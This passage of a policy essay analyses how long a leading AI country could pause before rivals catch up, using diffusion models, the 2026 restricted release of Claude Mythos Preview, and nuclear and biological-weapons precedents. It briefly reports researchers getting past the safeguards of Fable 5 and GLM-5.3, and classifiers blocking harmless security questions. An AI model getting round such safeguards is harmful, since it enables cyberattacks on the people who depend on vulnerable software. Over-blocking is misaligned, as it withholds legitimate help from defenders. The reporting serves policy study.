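If the first runner spends a year at half speed, she can later stand still for nearly four months less before being overtaken. At 2 kilometres a month she stays in front indefinitely, but she has less and less time to react if the second runner suddenly speeds up. A country that slowed down early to be careful therefore couldn't count on being able to stop for a full year later, when its models were more dangerous.

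A real leader's minimum safe speed depends on chips. If two countries are equally capable and use chips equally well, the one that devotes more computing power to research will move ahead. Suppose the United States has six times as much computing power as China, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate, and China puts half of its computing power into research. The United States would then have to put at least a twelfth of its own, or about 8 percent, into research to be sure of keeping its lead.

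Gan finds a much lower minimum, 0.86 percent, because the follower in that calibration does far less of its own research. A leader that spent only 0.5 percent would lose its lead after about 20 months.

AI Futures Project's suggested rule would leave American companies 5 percent of their computing power to make models more capable. That is well above 0.86 percent but below 8. The group assumes that the safety research required by the rule might advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent, bringing the total to 10. With a nine-to-one advantage in computing power, 5.6 percent would be enough to keep the lead. The rule is therefore close to the limit on current estimates of China's chips, though if it fell a little short, the lead would shrink only slowly. Companies would also have to publish most of the safety research, so any published findings that improved capabilities would reach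 Chinese developers too.

### Slowing the follower

A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower down. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. Gan also tried larger cuts in the fuller model. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of algorithms, raised the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Two other cuts represent restrictions on chips. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raised the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raised it to 13.3. The comparison doesn't account for what each measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

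Halving everything a rival learns from the leader adds only three months, partly because the cut takes effect only on the day of the halt. If the second runner's rope lost half its strength that day, she would need 16.5 months to catch up. If it lost half its strength a year earlier, while the first runner was still running at full speed, the gap would grow from 60 to 93 kilometres before the halt and she would need 21 months. A government that intends to slow its developers down therefore has good reason to improve their security first. Anthropic's hope for a 12-to-24-month lead likewise depends on acting against distillation and chip smuggling while American models are still improving.

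### How much depends on the diffusion share

Gan inferred the 80 percent from the assumed year, so other shares are worth testing. The table shows the catch-up time in months for several shares, using the version with constant speeds.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
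| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

When the share is below about 50 percent, diffusion adds little, and a leader that stops can stay ahead for not much longer than its raw lead. The long halts are all in the bottom two rows, where small changes in the share also change the result most.

Nobody has measured that share for Chinese developers. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 but was nowhere near the whole explanation (*On Kimi K3*). This doesn't settle the share, because diffusion also includes published research, theft and what former employees remember. Mansfield's data on industrial imitation suggest about 30 percent for equally able firms. The share could well be higher for AI, since rivals can learn more from a model's outputs than from most products, but 80 percent would be far above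 the industrial average.

The size of the lead also matters. After Kimi K3, the Council on Foreign Relations put China six to eight months behind, in the upper half of AI Futures Project's range. The lead between laboratories may be longer, because American companies have often held back finished models for months. If that lead were nine months, a diffusion share of only 45 percent would be enough to make catching up take a year. With that lead and a share of 80 percent, the leader could stop for 18 months.

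One outside forecast is close to the one-year estimate, but it assumes that American companies keep releasing models that Chinese developers can learn from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) puts Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch AI's index and projects that Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The projection extends the Chinese trend, and the projected wait exceeds five months largely because American scores have been rising faster than Chinese ones. If diffusion matters as much as Gan's calibration implies, a real halt would have slowed the Chinese trend and made the wait longer than 11 months. Moonshot and Z.ai are each on steeper trends that would reach the same score in under nine months.

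### A check against China's chips

The fuller model also gives an estimate of how much research the follower does itself, which outsiders can compare with what they know about China. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace when both have equally good AI models. The calibration assumes that doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing power, so 13 percent of the leader's pace corresponds to 1.7 percent of its computing power.

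China has much more computing power than the calibration implies. Estimates of its national total range from about a ninth to a fifth of the American total. Even DeepSeek alone had about four times as much relative to the leader as the calibration implies, since it held barely 1 percent of the world's advanced computing power and Google held 15 percent.

Gan also ran the model with stronger followers, all starting six months behind. A follower with about a fourteenth of the leader's computing power for research caught up in 9.1 months, and one with about a sixth caught up in 7.6. With no diffusion, a follower that progressed at the leader's pace needed exactly six months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needed only 4.4 months, less than its initial lag, because it had more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. If the national chip estimates are a fair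 guide to Chinese research, the United States could stop for roughly seven and a half to eight and a half months before China caught up.

China's chip totals may not be a fair guide, because the chips are spread over many companies, some are awkward to train on, and many are used to serve customers. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. If research speed rose in proportion to computing power, a pace of 13 percent would correspond to about an eighth of the leader's chips, which is much closer to China's actual position and would make a year more plausible.

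China might also respond to a halt by trying harder. If the second runner doubled her own speed to 4 kilometres a month when the first runner stopped, she would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. A government that saw a chance to take the lead could move chips from many companies to one project, as Stalin concentrated resources on the bomb after Hiroshima. Gan's model leaves out this response, because its follower keeps to a fixed plan whatever the leader does.

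### Ideas the follower has not used yet

Diffusion in the model depends only on the current gap. A real follower has a backlog of papers it has read but not tested, answers it has collected but not trained on, and methods a new employee has just described. It could keep working through these at its old speed after the leader stopped.

In the extreme case, a backlog of methods not yet adopted would remove the whole benefit that a halted leader gets from diffusion. Suppose Chinese developers adopted every American method exactly six months after its first use. On the day of a halt, they would still have six months' worth of methods to adopt, so China would draw level in six months even if it had never had an idea of its own. A halt would therefore last longer than the raw lead only if the diffusion share were high and diffusion also weakened as the gap closed.

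Distillation probably helps a follower less as it catches up, because a rival model's answers teach the follower's model less once it can solve most of the same problems. A published method, however, is just as useful to a follower two months behind as to one six months behind, provided the follower hasn't yet applied it. Followers will always have some methods they haven't yet benefited from, since a method has to go through a training run before it improves a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for such a run.

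A three-month backlog would shorten the catch-up time only a little. If the second runner kept up 10 kilometres a month for three months after the halt, before the rope began to weaken, she would catch up in 11.2 months instead of 12.1. With a backlog of four and a half months, she would catch up in 9.7. A leader could keep the backlog small by withholding its latest papers and models in the months before it stopped.

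### When AI does the research

A lead of a given length becomes more valuable as AI takes over AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that much of this research is software engineering, so a model that can do the engineering speeds up work on its own successors. On Gan's 18-month path from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, a six-month lead amounts to about 6 percent of the total progress at the start, 20 percent after a year, and 71 percent at the end.

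In a simulated race at full speed, the gap in capability grows more than tenfold, but the time the leader could halt before the follower catches up falls only from 12 months to 9.9. A leader that waited until late in the period to halt would have slightly less time but would be much further ahead during it. It would also have to time the halt more precisely, because 40 percent of the progress comes in the last two of the 18 months, and an order to stop that came two months late would miss most of what it was meant to prevent.

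The catch-up time stays steady only if capabilities spread fast enough to close a gap ten times as wide in the same time. This would be difficult if the leader kept its best research models to itself, and the follower would then fall further behind before any halt. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to be able to run more of the best AI systems as researchers, so their lead could grow even if their advantage in chips did not.

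Automation can also help a follower after a halt. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers are distilling American models just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research, and notes that MiniMax already credits its M2.7 model with helping in its own training. A follower that has distilled a good research assistant keeps it when the leader stops. The assistant, acquired through diffusion, then raises *a*, the follower's own speed, which matters most just before it catches up. A later halt would leave the follower with more of this help.

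The 18-month figure is uncertain. According to Gan, AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this transition have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A slower transition would make each month of lead worth less, but it would barely change the inference about diffusion. When Gan doubled the length to 36 months, the implied share rose only from 81 to 82 percent.

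Losing the lead might not be permanent either. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that chips accumulate during a pause, so development would go faster once it resumed. In Gan's calibration, a leader that halted alone for 36 months would fall behind, restart with 64 times its original computing power and still finish first, in month 40. But this result again depends on the follower being weak. By the same equations, a follower with a sixth of the leader's computing power would finish within about 32 months, before the leader restarted.

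### What data would settle the question

If the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*, it should progress faster when it is far behind than when it is close. Suppose the second runner covered 10 kilometres in a month when she was 60 kilometres behind and 6 when she was 30 behind. Dividing the 4-kilometre difference in speed by the 30-kilometre difference in the gap gives a *δ* of about 0.13. The remaining 2 kilometres a month are her own speed, *a*.

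Doing this with benchmark scores would be unreliable. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index is about 11 points wide, more than the average gap between open and closed models. If a test happened to overstate a Chinese model's ability, the gap would look small that month and the progress after it would look slow. Random errors of this kind would look like diffusion even if there were none. The choice of index matters too. scaling01 finds that Chinese models are on course to pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but do not catch up on Epoch AI's.

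Developers' own records would be more direct evidence. The newsletter article *America First* proposes tracking how much of each new model from outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American ones. A developer could estimate part of this by counting the training examples and methods it took from rivals. But this count would probably overstate how much a leader's halt would slow the follower, because the follower could replace some of the borrowed material with its own work or buy data elsewhere.

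The most informative event would be for one Chinese developer to suddenly lose access to American models' outputs while a similar developer kept it. The difference in their progress would show how much the outputs had contributed. An immediate slowdown would suggest that diffusion follows the current gap, as Gan assumes, while a slowdown that began several months later would suggest a backlog. A single American company withholding a model would be a weaker test, because its competitors' models would stay on sale and its methods could still leak. Any slowdown that followed would show only the minimum that Chinese developers learn from American ones.

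## The delayed release of Claude Mythos in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public to protect the world's software rather than to slow its rivals. Anthropic had found that the general-purpose model was exceptionally good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model, and nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to the public. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic has published running counts of the flaws and repairs, and outsiders tested rival models as they appeared.

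### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model's restricted release on 7 April. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in the software they depend on. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

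Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it could prevent their misuse. It released two on 9 June, a week after Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced about 150 more partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation. If a request concerns hacking, biology or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards, only to Glasswing partners.

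Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and RANE (2026) reports that the White House was worried about Chinese access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed nothing unusual, because weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier.

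Anthropic withheld the whole model for nine weeks and has kept the model's full hacking capabilities from the general public ever since. In October it opened a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

OpenAI had set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to write fake news and spam. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. By then, researchers at Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the caution had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous.

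### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't keep a dangerous AI capability rare for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, and that trying to do so would require intrusive controls. But only a few well-funded developers can reach a new capability at first, so everyone else gets some warning. Toner would use that time to make society harder to harm, which for hacking means repairing software and improving defences. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

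A leader can end the buffer at once by releasing a dangerous model to everyone without safeguards. If it restricts the model instead, the buffer lasts until another developer releases a comparable one that attackers can use freely, so its length depends largely on the followers.

### How soon rivals had similar skills

A hacker needs to find a flaw and then build an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not. In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. Most of the tests measure exploit-building. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, the best models would have reached its level around November 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a step up in hacking ability, which was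 already improving rapidly across models.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the partners were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Of the Mythos Preview findings sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, only one was a genuine flaw, and it was minor. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and identifies more reliably which flaws matter.

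OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out later in April, two to three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. Some testers thought it equalled Mythos Preview, partly because they compared it with an earlier, weaker version of that model. According to SC Media, GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview around the start of July on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

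Open-weight models took longer. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models gained it in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Four released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven out of ten.

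Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, came closer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its scores beside those of Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. That near-tie means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the test has become too easy to separate the best models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. On another exploit-building test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

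| Event in 2026 | Weeks after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, much weaker at building exploits | 2 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 passes Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | about 12 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 18 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 20 |

Whether the buffer ended after 20 weeks depends on how closely an open model must match Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding supports Anthropic's own decision in April. Epoch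 AI, by contrast, estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Counting back from August, that makes it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Twenty weeks is therefore the shortest reasonable estimate of the buffer, and attackers may still lack an open model that fully matches Mythos Preview.

Withholding Mythos Preview probably did little to slow Z.ai. GPT-5.5 was on sale from April, and the American security agencies say Z.ai was distilling it. Z.ai also made progress of its own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 in training for finding flaws, and that the model's skill at building exploits rose much further than intended.

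### What defenders did with the time

Organisations that owned the code they were checking moved quickly. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times as many software patches as usual.

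Open-source software fared much worse. Anyone can read and reuse this software, and companies everywhere build on it, but volunteers often maintain it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches.

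Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports will turn out to be false alarms.

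People were the bottleneck at every stage. Claude models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, confirming 94 percent as real. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Willison (2026) reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, had received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. Craig-Wood found something worth examining in about three-quarters of them. Z.ai added to the load by listing 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 projects.

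The headline numbers also overstate the danger of the flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and could not reconcile Anthropic's published records. In early autumn, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed 202. Both counts date from shortly after GLM-5.3's weights became public, so by either count, maintainers had patched within the 20 weeks only a small part of the flaws Claude had found in open-source projects.

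A patch protects people only once they install it, and Anthropic's count doesn't measure installation. The delay before installation has become more dangerous because a published repair can show an attacker where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use repairs Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to build cheap attacks that worked against six recent Firefox releases. Mozilla could narrow this gap by sending out repairs sooner after publishing them, but many organisations also take a long time to install updates. A sudden increase in patches therefore makes software safer but also shows attackers more flaws they could exploit.

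The software industry's disclosure timetable leaves even more time for attacks. Researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing details of a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available. A maintainer who received a report in mid-June would have had only about ten weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and Anthropic sent most of its reports after May.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

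In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illicit resellers. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

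The rise began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, as one would expect if the buffer had just ended. The timing is weak evidence, however, because several other cheap open models were available and criminals were also gaining experience with AI tools. Some attackers also used resold access, so they didn't need to wait for an open model.

If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all these attacks, obscure flaws like the one in OpenBSD probably played little part in them. Most organisations would have gained more from using the buffer to install updates promptly and require a second proof of identity at login than from another thousand flaws found in open-source code. Anthropic gave similar advice in May. But the absence of the worst attacks that Mythos Preview might have made possible from the centre's account could also be a sign that defenders succeeded in preventing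 them.

### What the delay bought, and for whom

How much credit the delay deserves depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April with weak safeguards, attackers could have used the model about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3 was available to download. In May, Anthropic thought that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It then doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before Fable 5 came out. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the new safeguards without finding one, although AISI made some progress in a brief test. The nine-week delay therefore made the public release much safer, whether or not it also made the world's software more secure.

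The benefit to software is harder to separate from the money and attention that came with the project. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That is more than 20 times the number open-source maintainers had patched by then with help from the withheld model. A large campaign with existing models might have achieved much of what Glasswing did. Nobody has published the comparison that would test this, in which Mythos Preview and an older model search the same code on equal budgets.

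The security expert Bruce Schneier is more dismissive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust figures they can't check. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's analysis gives some support to that view, but it contradicts any claim that the model was unexceptional overall, since tests run by outsiders show a jump in its ability to build exploits.

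The partners gained the most. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they got a tool that many of their competitors lacked. Google, another partner, develops rival AI models. Anthropic's best defence is that these companies' software runs on billions of devices, so fixing its flaws also protects people outside the project. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, but this was small compared with the $100 million in credits, and open-source maintainers already had enough reports of flaws and too few people to deal with them.

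Smaller organisations that write their own software gained little from the delayed release. A hospital or local utility with a few programmers could not use Mythos Preview in April. From June it could use Fable 5, but the classifiers deliberately block many harmless security questions. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, attackers and defenders had the same access to it, and Anthropic did not open its broader programme for security professionals until October.

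Defenders also have to repeat the work as models improve. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview's help in the spring, but in November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown ones, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla has staff who can repair such flaws quickly, but the volunteers with almost 4,500 unpatched reports would still be working through them when the next buffer began.

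## What followed when earlier leaders held back

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for weeks. Governments and scientists have held back other dangerous technologies for months or years, and records and memoirs from both sides have since appeared for some of those cases. Four of them help show how far ahead the leader was, what it gave up, what its rivals did, and whether it could have restarted in time. In the first case the leader considered restraint and rejected it, so what its rivals would have done had it held back is partly guesswork.

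### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 and 1950

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States already had a large stock of them. Its lead in hydrogen bombs was much smaller. American physicists had studied them at low priority for seven years and still had no workable design. The Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

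The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. The advisers thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but objected that such a weapon would mainly kill civilians. They still recommended making more nuclear material, developing smaller bombs for the battlefield, and continuing research on boosting, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

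Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Oppenheimer later conceded under questioning that this meant opposing the programme itself, not only a crash effort. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because outsiders would probably detect a test. Both groups accepted that the Soviet Union might go ahead anyway, and argued that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

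President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building the weapon. At a final seven-minute meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers nodded, he said the country had no choice.

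Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that a high-level Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's order, and that on 26 February the government set 1954 as the target for a one-megaton bomb. But Soviet physicists had been working on the problem since 1946. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders added a second team in 1948 because information from the spy Klaus Fuchs convinced them that the Americans were making an intensive effort. The American work still had low priority at the time.

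Andrei Sakharov, who joined the second team and later became a dissident, doubted that an American renunciation would have changed this. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or as stupidity, and pressed on either way. Sakharov was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, but he knew the programme from the inside and had no wish to excuse American hawks. The advisers who hoped for Soviet restraint had weaker grounds. Bundy notes that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave solid reasons for the hope.

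### York's case that waiting was safe

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the United States could have safely waited even if Sakharov was right. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and compared what happened with two alternatives.

| | First American two-stage test | First Soviet two-stage test |
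|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In both alternatives, the United States is warned by the Soviet test of August 1953, in which a single-stage bomb with some fusion fuel yielded about 400 kilotons. The United States would already have tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, as it did in November 1952, so the Soviets would have caught up in explosive power but not moved ahead. If an American crash programme had begun in August 1953 and moved at the pace of the real one, it would have succeeded by April 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster, because by 1953 the United States had better computers and results from its boosting tests.

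In the worst case, the first American test would have come between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it, reducing a three-year lead to a rough tie. York considered this tolerable because getting from a first test to a large number of weapons usually takes years, and the United States had more factories and far more atomic bombs.

York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken longer, because the American tests showed them that a much better design existed. Soviet records partly support this. After the American test of November 1952, Beria, the secret police chief, ordered more effort on the single-stage design his scientists already had. After a second big American test, on 1 March 1954, the scientists concluded that the Americans must have found an effective two-stage design, and by the end of April they had found the principle themselves. York also suspected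 that fallout from the 1952 test had given them clues, but Sakharov's memoirs suggest otherwise. He and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

Other evidence makes a long delay less certain. Goncharov notes that Soviet physicists had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before the American test, and that Sakharov had suggested the general idea in January 1949. They might have found it on their own within a year or two of when they actually did.

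Bundy accepted York's technical argument but disagreed with him about the politics. A president who had renounced the bomb and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage, so Bundy thought Truman chose rightly between the options he was given. But he complained that nobody had offered Truman a better one, such as proposing to the Soviet Union that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Each could have monitored the other from outside its borders, using the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test, and both could have continued theoretical work. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this, but no official asked them to elaborate. In 1952 a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer urged the government not to hold its first hydrogen bomb test, but the government went ahead with it.

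### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The superpowers did stop testing six years later, when fallout from test explosions was alarming people around the world. The Soviet Union, which was behind, stopped first, announcing a halt in March 1958 just after finishing a series of tests. The United States carried out more than 70 tests before the end of October, and the Soviet Union resumed testing during that period. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped while they negotiated a treaty.

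The United States had roughly nine times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union by 1961, so a pause in testing did not directly threaten its lead. But the pause did keep engineers from confirming that new designs worked. For example, they could not test a safer version of the warhead for the new Polaris missile, so they fitted a mechanical safety device, which later proved unreliable.

No treaty bound anyone to the halt. France, which had not joined it, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that he had decided to resume testing. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only one who openly objected. He argued that new tests would have little technical value and would damage international security, but he then helped to prepare them. The tests began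 on 1 September. In just over two months the Soviet Union set off more than 50 explosions, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons.

The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test, but it needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. President Kennedy explained the difficulty in a March 1962 speech, saying that first-rate scientists will not keep preparing for an experiment that may never take place. He thought the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains in weaponry, and said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The delay did the United States little visible harm because its arsenal was much larger. A leader only a few months ahead could not have been so relaxed about such a delay.

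In 1963 the two sides tried restraint again, signing a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the US government keep its weapons laboratories strong and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. That condition dealt with the problem Kennedy had described, but it also kept weapons research going.

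### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. He ordered the stocks destroyed and limited research to defence. American field trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could work over large areas, so he was giving up a real capability.

Nixon gave up little security by renouncing biological weapons, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons were also cheap, and might one day have let a poor country threaten a rich one. A country with a large nuclear arsenal therefore had a selfish reason to discourage their development, which made restraint easier in this case than it first appears.

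Other governments followed, at least formally. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and possessing such weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined it. The convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and, in about 1973, set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat to hide a large expansion of its programme. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

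Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. This is close to the reaction Sakharov expected to an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb. American intelligence may have added to the Soviets' disbelief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has reported that the FBI fed Soviet spies false stories of a secret American biological programme, apparently to make the Soviets waste money.

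Disbelief was probably not the main cause of the expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), senior biologists persuaded the leadership that the country had fallen behind in molecular biology, which could produce better weapons. They might have made the same case more forcefully if the American programme had continued.

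The United States took almost 20 years to learn how large the Soviet germ weapons programme was. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. The United States could presumably have rebuilt its own programme in a few years if it had wanted to, but for most of that time it had no clear signal that it should. The delay did it no serious harm because it could deter a germ attack without germ weapons of its own.

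### The pause on recombinant DNA

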